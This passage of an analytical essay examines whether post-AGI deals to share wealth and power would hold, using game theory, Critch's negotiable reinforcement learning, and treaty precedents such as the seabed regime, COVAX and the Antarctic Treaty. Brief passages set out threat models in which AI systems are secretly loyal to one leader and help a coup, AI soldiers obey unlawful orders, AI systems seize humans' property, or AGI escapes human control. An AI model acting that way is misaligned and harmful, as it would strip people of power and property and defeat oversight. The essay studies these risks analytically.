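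Goldstein and Salib do not propose a voting rule or any safeguard against the host country seizing the laboratory, and they concede that coordination between the two countries will be difficult. Still, their design may protect the host's rival better than votes would. If each country kept its own copy of the model and its half of the computers at home, and the host seized the laboratory, its rival would stop receiving improvements but would still have a working AGI. All other countries would depend on one of the two powers.

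China may also be less worried about losing a race than Goldstein and Salib assume. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that prospects for AI diplomacy have improved since the two countries' leaders discussed AI in May 2026. But merging their best laboratories would require far more trust than safety talks do. In 2025, Bostrom saw only a remote possibility that both countries would give up their national projects for a joint one.

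### Would several projects be safer than one?

A joint project has many owners but may have only one model and one chain of command. Anyone who captured it would face no rival with a similar system. If several companies or countries had their own AGI, capturing one would leave the others able to resist. MacAskill partly accepts this objection. He lists concentration and abuse of power among the disadvantages an international project has compared with regulated private companies, and it is one of his main hesitations about the plan.

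He replies that separate projects may not stay separate, and that a race could leave one of them far ahead. Racing would also encourage all of them to neglect safety. With a temporary monopoly, the developers could slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking them. Also, the alternative to an international project might be a purely American one, which would put fewer limits on any single government.

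Suppose a small group has a 10% chance of capturing the joint project. If separate projects would otherwise stay roughly level, merging them creates a new danger. But if competition has a 30% chance of leaving one project overwhelmingly ahead, and its owners would use that lead to dominate everyone else, the joint project is safer. Nobody has reliable estimates of either probability, so people can reasonably disagree about which is better.

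MacAskill also argues that a coalition of democracies is unlikely to become a dictatorship, because each member would demand protection against the others and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. If each of nine leaders had an independent 5% chance of wanting to seize power, the chance that at least six of them would want to is roughly one in a million. But this is reassuring only if nobody can seize power without the support of six leaders. If the American president could order troops into the data centres, the risk would be 5% again.

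Separate companies may also be less independent than they look. If they are all in the United States, one government can regulate or nationalise them all. Dividing AGI between countries does more to keep power plural than dividing it between companies in one country. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes the deal in *AI 2040* as a verified slowdown. The deal would leave the United States and China with separate projects. Bostrom thinks that competition between companies would be better if AGI turned out to be much like earlier technologies, but that a single project might be needed if AGI could escape human control.

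### Whose aims would a shared AI serve?

Even if nobody seized the project, the owners would have to tell the AI how to act when they disagreed. One approach is to give each owner's aims a fixed weight and have the AI maximise the weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's result about people choosing rules for a society. Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that fixed weights can miss gains when the owners also disagree about what is likely to happen.

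In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If they instead agree that Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob gets all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this plan, although it will leave one of them with nothing.

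No fixed weights would make the robot follow it. If Alice's weight is between a third and two-thirds, the robot always splits the cake. If her weight is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if her weight is lower, Bob does. To follow it, the robot has to give more weight to whoever turns out to be right.

Critch proved that this holds for any plan that is efficient by the owners' own beliefs, meaning that no other plan would make one of them expect more without making the other expect less. With two owners, A and B, the AI must always choose the action that maximises:

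(A's starting weight × the probability A gave to what has happened × the benefit A now expects) + (the same product for B)

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A thinks an event is 80% likely while B thinks it is 20% likely. If the event happens, the ratio of A's weight to B's becomes 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. If a second event to which they gave the same probabilities also happens, the ratio becomes 0.64 to 0.04, or 16 to 1. A then has about 94% of the total weight, although neither owner changed its aims or did anything wrong. If the second event had not happened, the weights would have been equal again.

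Both owners like this arrangement at the start because each expects to win the bet. A expects its share of the weight to average 68% after the first event, and B expects the same for itself. Their expectations add up to 136%, so at least one of them is too optimistic.

Making the split depend on a future event could make a deal possible between rivals who are both too confident. Suppose the United States and China, with the logarithmic preferences in Forethought's model, are each 95% sure of winning a race for 10,000 units. Each demands at least 6,310 units, so no fixed split satisfies both. If they can name an event that each is 95% sure will go its way, they could agree that whoever is right gets 9,500 units and the other gets 500. Each side values that prospect as much as a guaranteed 8,200 units, so both would rather sign than race. But the deal would still give one side 19 times as much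 as the other.

### Would the losing side stay?

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) suggests that making such bets explicit could lead to better contracts, "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" after the bets are settled. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) looks at how the plan would seem to the losing side as the AI carried it out.

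They trained a simple AI to move across a simulated frozen lake on behalf of two owners. The first owner wanted it to reach one goal and believed every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach a different goal and believed the AI would slip on 20% of its moves. In the version where it never slipped, the AI first headed for the second owner's goal. After eight successful moves, the weight it gave the second owner relative to the first had fallen to about a sixth of its original value, and the AI turned towards the first owner's goal.

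The second owner had expected to do well until that turn, when its expected reward fell sharply. When Desai and colleagues ran the AI in the slippery version, it slipped on its first move. The first owner had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero immediately. Desai and colleagues note that losing parties may be tempted to stop cooperating. The owners in their setup could only watch, but governments could recall their scientists or restart a national project.

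Whether a government would stay in the project depends on how much the AI still gives it and how much it could get by leaving. With logarithmic preferences, the AI would divide 10,000 units in proportion to the weights, so at 16 to 1 the government with the smaller weight would get 588. That government would value an even chance of winning a new race only as much as 100 guaranteed units, so it should stay. If its utility were instead proportional to its resources, the AI would give it nothing and a new race would be worth 5,000 units, so it would leave if it could. A government might also stay because it could no longer leave, so its staying would not mean that power was still plural.

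The loser might also think the other side had cheated. For example, if the bet was about whose chips would perform better, the winner might have delayed the loser's supplies. Critch warns that owners may misreport their beliefs to gain an advantage, and his proof assumes that they already know each other's beliefs. Efficiency does not guarantee fairness, because an AI that serves only one owner can be efficient.

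The owners could limit the damage by agreeing that neither side's share will ever fall below a certain level. In the example where each side is 95% confident, they could guarantee the loser 2,000 units instead of 500. Each would value the revised deal at about 7,460 guaranteed units, less than the 8,200 for the original deal but still more than the 6,310 it would demand to give up racing. The loser would need to hold its share in a form it controlled, such as computers on its own territory, unless the owners had also built AI systems to enforce the guarantee. If its share existed only as a number in the joint AI's instructions, whoever controlled the AI could change that number.

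## Why would a party that has pulled ahead keep its promise?

A government or company that signs an advance agreement promises to share wealth it doesn't have yet. If it pulls ahead, it will have to share that wealth at a time when nobody may be able to force it to. Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a shift in power may remove a party's reason to keep a promise it had reason to make.

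### A promise that both sides would like to believe

*Rationalist Explanations for War* gives two main reasons why rational states fail to find a bargain: private information and commitment problems. Suppose one state is growing stronger than its neighbour and wants to guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer this guarantee to a costly war but know it will be worthless once the rising state dominates. The neighbour may therefore attack while it still can.

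The rising state could try to compensate its neighbour in advance. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows why this may fail. The compensation must be worth at least as much as the neighbour could secure by using its strength now. If the rising state can't provide that much immediately, it has to promise the rest for later, and it will want to break that promise if power shifts far and fast enough.

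AGI would make the problem worse, because nearly all the wealth would arrive after the shift in power. In the example from *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, the United States and China control 10 units each today, and the winner will control 10,000. Suppose China expects the United States to pull ahead for good, but thinks a war now would destroy a fifth of the eventual wealth and give each side an even chance of taking all the rest. With logarithmic utility, China values that war as much as 89 guaranteed units. The United States has only 10 units to hand over today, so most of the payment would have to be a promise. Once ahead, the United States could break the promise and take back the 10 units too. China might then choose war, even though a guaranteed payment of less than 1% of the 10,000 units would have satisfied it.

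The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this problem creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence. If so, disbelief in the promise could lead to war long before anyone breaks it.

The same problem arises within countries. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson consider elites who face a threat of revolution. The elites can promise to redistribute wealth, but the poor have little reason to believe them, because the threat will pass and the elites will still be in charge. Giving the poor the vote is more convincing because it lets them decide about redistribution themselves. So a party that expects to lose its bargaining power should ask for control as well as payments.

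*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) summarises an argument that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to a large mass of workers who could easily organise. If AI takes away that economic power, workers may lose their political power too.

### Courts and sanctions need a stronger party behind them

A court relies on police and officials to carry out its judgments. If a company's AI systems came to run the police, the court would depend on the company to enforce a ruling against itself.

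Sanctions can work without a court if they hurt the target much more than they hurt the countries imposing them. Trammell and Patel give the example of Switzerland, which gave up banking secrecy after the United States passed a law in 2010 threatening a 30% tax on American payments to foreign banks that failed to report their American customers. Switzerland could not grow fast enough to make that threat harmless, because its economy depended on a limited number of workers. If robots did all the work, the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and be able to threaten anyone who tried to sanction it.

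Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and doubles its output every year, while everyone else grows by 3%. It would produce more than all the others combined within two years. Sanctions that cut its output by a fifth would set it back by less than four months.

A bad reputation would also matter less. States keep promises partly so that others will deal with them again, but a party that gains a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its word can take what it would otherwise have to bargain for.

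### When does breaking the deal pay?

A party that has pulled ahead can compare what it keeps under the deal with what it could expect from breaking it. Let s be its promised share, q the chance that a breach would succeed, and u its utility. If success brings all 10,000 units and failure leaves it with 1, it does at least as well by keeping the deal when:

u(s) ≥ q × u(10,000) + (1 − q) × u(1)

Under an even split, s is 5,000. With logarithmic utility, the condition becomes 3.7 ≥ 4q, so a breach is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 92.5%. With utility proportional to resources, the threshold is about 50%. The same thresholds determined whether a country would accept an even split, because a breach is a gamble for the same prize. Preferences that make a deal more attractive therefore also give a country less reason to break it.

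The limits change with the share that the stronger party keeps:

| Stronger party's share under the deal | Breach pays above (logarithmic utility) | Breach pays above (proportional utility) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 10% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A promise to hand over a tenth is therefore much safer than a promise to hand over half. But a party certain of success would break even the smallest promise, whichever kind of utility it had, because 10,000 units are better than 9,900.

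The stronger party can also wait. It can honor an even split while a breach has a 60% chance of succeeding, keep building its strength, and break the deal when the chance reaches 95%. If a breach is worthwhile only when it is very likely to succeed, that may only delay it, unless something stops the chance from rising.

These limits also depend on failure being disastrous. If a failed breach left the stronger party with 1,000 units instead of 1, the limit for an even split under logarithmic utility would fall from 92.5% to 70%. If failure left that party no worse off than keeping its promise, any chance of success would be worth taking. Threats of retaliation are useful only if the weaker side can still carry them out.

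### Motives that don't depend on punishment

A party certain of success may still have little to gain by breaking its promise. With logarithmic utility, going from 5,000 units of resources to 10,000 is worth the same as going from 10 to 20 today. The party would therefore keep a promise to split resources evenly if it valued keeping its word more than doubling its resources. If it owed only a tenth, even a mild reluctance to break its word would be enough, because doing so would increase its resources by only about 11%. If utility were instead proportional to resources, breaking an even split would gain it 500 times its present holdings, so it would have to value keeping its word much more.

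Many people want things that would take up only a small part of such wealth. Giving each of 8.3 billion people $50,000 a year would cost $415 trillion, more than three times what the world now produces. If the world economy grew 500-fold, as total resources do in the two-country example, the payments would take less than 0.7% of output. A ruler who cared only slightly about strangers might willingly pay that much.

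That ruler might still refuse to share power. Half of all resources would make a rival state rich, but they would also let it build an army.

Moral commitment also has to outlast the people who feel it. The United States' climate pledges depended on who was president, and a deal about the stars would need to survive many more changes of government. If each new government had a 90% chance of honouring the deal, the chance that ten in a row would honour it is about 35%. Leaders who want to break a deal rarely have to admit it, since they can claim that the other side cheated first.

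Divided leadership can slow a breach, because a president may need the support of a parliament, judges and generals, and some of them may object. But they will protect a foreign rival only if they care about the promise or would lose something from the breach. If it would make them all richer, they may all support it. A leader could also use part of the gains to buy off anyone who objected.

These motives are unreliable, but they can still make a deal worth signing. Suppose the race continues, each country has an even chance of winning, and the winner owes the loser a tenth of the prize. A country that intends to pay gives up very little if it wins, and it is saved from ruin if it loses and the other side pays. With logarithmic utility, it should sign if it thinks the other side is at least 2% likely to pay. If the winner owed half, the threshold would be about 8%. A country that had to stop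 racing or disarm as part of the deal would need much more confidence that the other side would pay, because signing could ruin its chance of winning.

### Subordinates who can refuse

Leaders who decide to break a deal still need people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, a KGB commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament during an attempted coup, which collapsed soon afterwards.

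Suppose a leader can seize a rival's share only if 20 commanders all obey, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying. The seizure has a 12% chance of success. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the commanders, the chance rises to 59%. With one human commander left, the chance is 90%, but a leader who has logarithmic utility and already holds half the prize would still keep the deal if the commander's refusal meant ruin. With no human commanders left, success is certain. Real commanders do not decide independently, since one refusal can encourage others, but the calculation shows how much protection the last few people might give.

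Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by letting a small group seize power without many other people's help. They worry about AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to one leader, and about leaders who keep the most capable systems for themselves. They write about coups within a country, but AI soldiers that cannot refuse orders would be just as useful to a government breaking a treaty.

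The engineers who train AI systems might refuse to help break the promise. In one online discussion of property after AGI, a commenter argues that it would be hard for a chief executive to make a company's AI serve him personally. He would have to replace the safety researchers with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, then spend months changing every important model without anyone alerting the government. Another commenter replies that Stalin rose by appointing loyal people to key positions, and that staff might go along if the chief executive gave them a plausible excuse.

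Both arguments have some merit, but the protection engineers provide would weaken if AI systems took over training their successors. Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, but that would help only if the leader could not have them retrained.

### Would property rights survive AGI?

Shares and star credits are also promises, which depend on someone continuing to recognise who owns what. Trammell and Patel assume that property rights will survive. They argue that once machines can do all the work, almost all income will go to the owners of capital, and the people who start out richest and save the most will own a growing share of that capital. In a note introducing their essay, Patel expects the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to control all the galaxies.

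*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an earlier argument for a similar outcome, in which inequality stays the same instead of growing. The argument is that everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone's capital would grow at the same rate. On either view, who owns what at the start matters a great deal, which is a strong reason to agree on a fair division first.

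Critics reply that these predictions take the hardest conditions for granted, namely that people will keep control of their capital, that governments will still be able to tax its richest owners, and that nobody will seize it. One critic observes that the heavy tax on capital that Trammell and Patel recommend would itself be a mild violation of property rights. He also doubts that AI systems would leave people's wealth alone. If the law let AI systems own capital, they would invest it better than people do and end up with nearly all of it. They might also respect one another's property while seizing humans' property, much as rulers have often taken the wealth of rich but powerless groups.

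The forum post *On owning galaxies* questions whether a chief executive whose AI obeys only him would resign just because the board showed him a document giving it the right to dismiss him. It adds that even a benevolent superintelligence would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it was built.

One commenter on the post suggests that a company's directors might divide the gains according to its share register, because they already answer to shareholders and would need some rule. But the commenter gave this only a 1–2% chance. A critic thought that people who had seized control together would more naturally split the gains equally among themselves and leave out absent shareholders.

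Another commenter defends property with an idea from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Animals that compete for territory can do better by defending what they hold and giving way to whoever arrived first elsewhere than by always fighting or always giving way. Wolf packs, for example, respect one another's boundaries surprisingly strictly without a court to enforce them. But this strategy is stable only if the harm from losing a fight outweighs the value of the territory. Two powers of similar strength might respect each other's galaxies for this reason, but a power that could take a galaxy at almost no risk would have no such reason to hold back. Property rights are therefore more likely to survive where power is already divided, and less likely to keep it divided.

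Trammell and Patel, who do not claim that property is secure on its own, suggest that people could keep some power even if nobody needed their work, because the ability to destroy things is also a form of power. They hope that people can keep enough destructive power to demand a say in the laws, but not enough to destroy the world. They compare keeping this power to exercise, which people once got from physical work and now have to arrange deliberately.

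In a comment on the essay, Kulveit replies that the most likely weapons, such as engineered viruses, would kill people but do little harm to a state run by machines. A state that feared such weapons would also have reason to reduce or confine its population. Kulveit is probably right about viruses, but his objection applies less to a rival government that could cut off the machines' electricity or chips. Such a government could still punish a breach if it kept this ability after falling behind.

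## Have earlier promises to share unclaimed resources held?

Governments have several times agreed what to do with a resource before they knew what it was worth or who would be able to take it. The deep seabed is the closest precedent for sharing AGI's wealth. Governments promised all of humanity a share of its minerals in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, when only a few rich countries had the technology to reach them. Nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially yet, but the United States is preparing to license mining outside the treaty.

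### A promise about the ocean floor

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly that the seabed beyond national waters could earn an international agency about $6 billion a year by 1975. Much of the interest was in nodules, potato-sized lumps of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt on the floor of the Pacific.

The convention adopted Pardo's idea. The United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* calls the seabed and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". No state or company may own any part of the seabed. An International Seabed Authority holds the rights to its resources on everyone's behalf and must share the financial benefits fairly, with particular attention to developing countries. The Authority can let companies sell the minerals they bring up, but nobody can sell humanity's underlying rights. Members also promised not to recognise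 any claim made outside these rules.

The convention used a version of "I cut, you choose" to stop companies from taking all the best sites. A company from a rich country that wants to explore must normally propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses one half to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The applicant has no reason to make one half worse, because it might be left with that half.

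### How rich states rewrote the terms

President Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, mainly because of its seabed rules, and most other industrialised countries also stayed out. By late 1993 enough countries had ratified it for it to take effect a year later, but hardly any of them could mine the seabed.

The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks since 1990 to get rich countries to join the Convention on the Law of the Sea. In the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, governments reaffirmed that the seabed was the common heritage of mankind, cited the spread of "market-oriented approaches", and agreed that the new text would prevail wherever it conflicted with Part XI.

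| Subject | 1982 terms | 1994 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mining technology | Companies had to sell it to the Enterprise on fair terms if it was not available elsewhere | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or gets it through joint ventures |
| Output | Limits to protect countries that mine the same metals on land | No limits |
| The Enterprise | Members had to finance its first mine | Members have no such duty, and it must start with joint ventures |
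| Later changes | Three-quarters of members could eventually change the mining system for everyone | Members dropped this procedure |
| Decisions | The Authority's council voted by large majorities or by consensus | Groups of states, such as the largest consumers of the metals, can also block a decision |

The new agreement could come into force only if at least seven of the states that had invested in seabed exploration accepted it, including five developed countries. The countries with the technology could therefore block it by acting together.

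Australia's delegate told the UN General Assembly that this was a moment to say "it is good, it is done" (*General Assembly Official Records*, 1994). Germany, Japan and Britain had all joined by 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved the treaty, and US provisional membership of the Authority ended in 1998. The agreement still reserves a council seat for the country that had the world's largest economy in 1994, the United States, if it ever joins.

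Developing countries were probably sensible to accept a much weaker bargain in 1994 than the one they had won in 1982, because a right to buy mining technology is worth little if none of the companies that own it are subject to the treaty. But they made these concessions before anyone had earned anything from the seabed, and they still failed to win over the United States, whose objections had counted most.

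### American licences since 2025

Congress had passed a seabed mining law in 1980 as a stopgap while the treaty talks continued. The US ocean agency, NOAA, issued four exploration licences under the law in 1984 but had never allowed commercial mining, according to Solicitors Journal's *The United States reactivation of deep seabed mining under DSHMRA*. The law firm Perkins Coie points out in *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) that the United States observed the convention as customary international law although it had not joined.

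That changed on 24 April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining. His order called the minerals "a core national security and economic interest", as Gibson Dunn's *Mining of the Deep-Sea* (2025) quotes it. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, soon applied for American permits through a US subsidiary. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The next day the subsidiary asked for commercial rights to 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, up from 25,000, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

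At least seven companies have applied since the order. The Authority's exploration contracts cover 1.23 million square kilometres in the main mining region, between Hawaii and Mexico. Alberts and Alegría calculate in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that companies have sought or received American rights to an area about half as large. Some of these claims overlap with areas the Authority reserves to benefit developing countries. If American companies mined those areas, they would take the half that other companies had given up under "I cut, you choose".

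NOAA holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, as long as miners show reasonable regard for other states. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this. Braw (2026), in *Mining without rules*, an Atlantic Council issue brief, says the order might put the United States in breach of customary law. But the treaty itself cannot bind a country that never ratified it. The United States followed most of the rules for four decades, while nobody could make money by breaking them, and changed course once its government decided the minerals mattered.

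By late November 2026, NOAA had not issued a commercial permit. The Metals Company expects a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026), but the government's timetable seems slower. A NOAA official told an industry conference that the agency would certify its first application for commercial mining within two months and issue its first permit within a year (van Dyke, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*). Certification means only that an application meets the legal requirements. Conservation groups have already sued over NOAA's certification of the company's exploration plans, arguing that the agency withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration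 Permit*, 2026).

The minerals may still prove to be worth little. In November 2026 the government awarded its first exploration leases in American waters, where the treaty's sharing rules do not apply. One company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). That price, about 19 cents an acre, suggests that even a willing buyer sees the seabed as a risky investment.

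The international system has also been slow. The Authority's annual meeting ended in summer 2026 without agreement on rules for commercial mining, and more than 45 states now want a moratorium to protect the ocean, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026). Many of the people who were supposed to share the proceeds may therefore prefer no mining, which would leave no proceeds to share. The Metals Company reports that its subsidiaries still hold contracts with the Authority for part of the same seabed, and that in July they won an order from an international tribunal requiring the Authority to follow due process in an inquiry into their conduct (TMC (2026)).

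Members of the treaty can still make American mining more expensive. Because they have promised not to recognise outside claims, their courts might refuse to treat the minerals as the miner's property. Braw doubts that foreign insurers and companies would be willing to take part. These threats work only while American miners need foreign insurers and buyers, and AGI might end that need.

### Vaccines promised before a pandemic

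In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians might never be able to afford. Countries settled the dispute in 2011 with a framework for flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Under it, a vaccine maker that wants samples has to sign a contract with the WHO and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it produces or reserving 10% for the WHO at an affordable price.

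These contracts resemble a windfall clause because companies sign them before a pandemic and owe vaccines only if one happens. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver, or whether their governments would let them. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, before the framework existed, Australia made the manufacturer CSL supply Australians before exporting vaccine to the United States.

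The framework did not cover coronaviruses. When COVID-19 arrived, countries and charities set up COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines for the whole world, before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Rich countries supported it but also bought most of the early supply directly from manufacturers. COVAX relied heavily on India's Serum Institute, and India halted exports in March 2021 as infections surged at home. By the end of that year, COVAX had delivered fewer than half of the 2 billion doses it had planned. By then most people in rich countries had received a vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest.

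India was a lower-middle-income country facing a deadly emergency, with no decisive strategic advantage, and its government put its own citizens first, as most governments would have done. COVAX's contract with the company was of little use once the government blocked exports. A company that promised to share AGI's benefits abroad would depend on its home government in the same way.

Governments tried to write better rules in the Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. Roughly half of humanity lives in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. If those countries got all of the 20% and could buy nothing else, people in richer countries would still get about four times as many doses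 each. But the promise would be an improvement on 2021, when some countries waited months for any vaccine.

The system that would put this into practice is in an annex, which governments postponed so that they could adopt the rest of the agreement. They missed their first deadline, May 2026. After more talks in November, they reaffirmed that they would finish by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). The agreement does not yet bind any country, because countries cannot start ratifying it until they have adopted the annex (Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026)).

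The main dispute is about when companies should have to sign a contract. Many poorer countries want anyone who uses data on a new virus to sign first. Richer countries reply that this would slow research when speed matters most. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed* (2026) describes a compromise from James Love of the nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International, under which scientists could use the data freely but companies would have to sign before selling a product. Sangeeta Shashikant, of the Third World Network, objects that poorer countries would have lost their leverage by then, because companies "can just say no" if the WHO has to chase them five years later.

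Love's proposal gives countries some leverage, because a company that refused to sign could not sell its product there. But a poor country that urgently needs a vaccine is unlikely to refuse it, and that country's market is worth little to the company. Shashikant seems right that countries should secure the commitment before they hand over what the other side needs. This also applies to countries whose chipmaking equipment an AGI project needs.

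The poorer countries are also losing leverage because the United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, is offering individual countries health aid in exchange for data on viruses. Each country may gain from such a deal, but the common system becomes less valuable to the United States with every sample it obtains this way. A group that wants to bargain for a share of AGI's benefits could break up in the same way if the leading country offered each member something immediately.

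### Two treaties about territory

In the Treaty of Tordesillas (1494), Spain and Portugal divided the lands they had yet to discover along a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands. Spain was to have everything to the west and Portugal everything to the east. Neither could measure longitude accurately, so they did not know exactly where the line ran. The treaty also did not settle where their claims would meet on the other side of the world, and in the 1520s both claimed the Moluccas, islands in what is now Indonesia that produced valuable cloves. In 1529 Spain sold its claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats.

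For a long time, both kingdoms followed the treaty, but loosely. Portuguese settlers in Brazil moved far beyond the line, and Spain colonised the Philippines, which lay on Portugal's side of the 1529 boundary. In 1750 the two governments replaced the old line with borders that mostly reflected who occupied what.

France, England and the Netherlands had never agreed to the division and ignored it. The Dutch began to drive the Portuguese out of the Moluccas in 1605. The people already living in these lands had no part in the treaty either, and many lost everything.

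The Antarctic Treaty (1959) has done much better. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them. All nine signed, along with three other countries. The treaty doesn't require any country to give up its claim, but it bans new claims, and nothing a country does there can strengthen an existing one. It also bans military bases and lets members inspect one another's stations.

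Britain and Argentina kept to the terms of the Antarctic Treaty even while they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Members later negotiated rules for mining in Antarctica, but Australia and France refused to ratify them, and in 1991 the members banned mining instead. From 2048 any of the main members can call a conference to review the ban. Russia's surveys have raised suspicions that it is prospecting for oil, though Russia says the surveys are scientific.

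The Antarctic Treaty did not require any country to pay or hand over anything. A country with an existing claim could comply by doing nothing, and did not have to admit that its claim was weak. Complying was much easier than giving a rival half of a vast fortune would be.

### What separates the agreements that held

| Agreement | What the parties promised | What changed | What the strongest party did |
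|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Tordesillas | Each kingdom would stay on its own side of a line | Explorers found valuable land, and other powers built fleets | Spain and Portugal bent the terms; the strongest outsiders ignored them |
| Antarctic Treaty | Nobody would expand a claim | More countries joined, but mining never became profitable | The United States complied |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Everyone would share the proceeds of seabed mining | Rich states objected, and later wanted the metals | The United States never ratified, and now accepts applications to mine outside the treaty |
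| WHO influenza framework | Companies would supply vaccines in a pandemic | No influenza pandemic has happened | Nobody has had to deliver |
| COVAX | Countries would buy and share vaccines together | Vaccines worked but were scarce | Rich countries bought their own first |

Some promises seem to have held largely because little was at stake. Antarctica's minerals lie under thick ice in one of the most expensive places on Earth to work. Rich states objected to the seabed rules from the start, but they had little reason to break them while mining could not make money. When resources such as cloves and vaccines became valuable, promises to share them came under strain almost immediately. A long period without breaches is therefore weak evidence that an agreement would survive a windfall.

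Clear and verifiable terms also help. Spain and Portugal argued for decades over a dividing line that neither could locate, while members of the Antarctic Treaty can inspect each other's stations. But being able to see a breach was not enough to prevent one. COVAX knew that its doses from India had stopped arriving, and NOAA publishes applications to mine the seabed. Verification is useful mainly when other parties can punish a breach.

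The number of countries that stay out of a treaty matters less than how powerful they are. The Law of the Sea Convention has 172 parties, but the United States, now the country most eager to mine the seabed without the Authority's permission, is not one of them. The Antarctic Treaty began with only 12 parties, but they included both superpowers and every country with a territorial claim. A treaty on AGI that nearly every government had signed would be of little use without the United States or China.

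The Antarctic Treaty has probably held because no strong party could gain much by leaving it. The other three conditions contribute to this. Low stakes keep the reward for leaving small, and verification lets other members respond quickly to violations. When every strong country is a member, none has to worry that an outsider will take what the members have left alone. AGI would make the reward for leaving extremely large, so a treaty about it would need to make the consequences of leaving correspondingly severe.

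### How far the comparison goes

No signatory to any of these agreements gained the kind of lead that AGI might give. The United States is the strongest country in the modern cases, but it still needs foreign trade and allies, and several other states have nuclear weapons. Spain overwhelmed the Aztec and Inca empires, but it had made no agreement with either beforehand. The precedents are therefore evidence of how governments behave when a promise becomes inconvenient, but not when nobody can punish them for breaking it.

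These cases are also not a random sample. They are famous, and agreements that collapsed at once or never got beyond a first draft are harder to find, so the cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. They also differ in so many ways that nobody can separate the effect of low stakes from that of good verification or complete membership.

The seabed case may be too pessimistic a precedent for a deal between equal rivals. In 1982 everyone already knew whose companies had the technology, so the rich countries were asked to give something up for little insurance in return. Two governments with even odds of winning the race to AGI would both be insured against losing it. But once one of them had won, it would be in much the same position as the countries that could mine the seabed.

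## Can inspection and retaliation hold a deal together while power shifts?

Two rivals could avoid that situation by making sure neither ever wins. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that the United States and China could grow in proportion throughout the transition, watch each other, and retaliate against small violations. Each government would then make a series of small promises instead of a single enormous one, and could check that its rival had kept the last promise before making the next.

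### How balanced growth would work

Suppose each country has 100 units of computing power, and they agree to double it every year.

1. Each country builds up to 200 units in the first year.
2. Each sends inspectors to count the other's chips.
3. If the inspectors find 210 units in the United States, it must build 30 fewer than planned in the second year.
4. If it refuses, China builds 30 more than planned.
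5. Both countries then return to the schedule.

The penalty is larger than the gain because inspectors will miss some violations. If they catch half of them, the penalty for a violation worth 10 units must be more than 20. But the penalty is small enough for the deal to survive a mistake. If China could respond only by cancelling everything, it might let minor violations pass, and these could add up. In an example from *Introducing Plan A*, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If they start equal, the American economy is about nine times as large after ten years.

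A serious violation might end cooperation for good. Game theorists who study repeated dealings between the same parties have a standard condition for when the threat of this is enough to keep a party honest:

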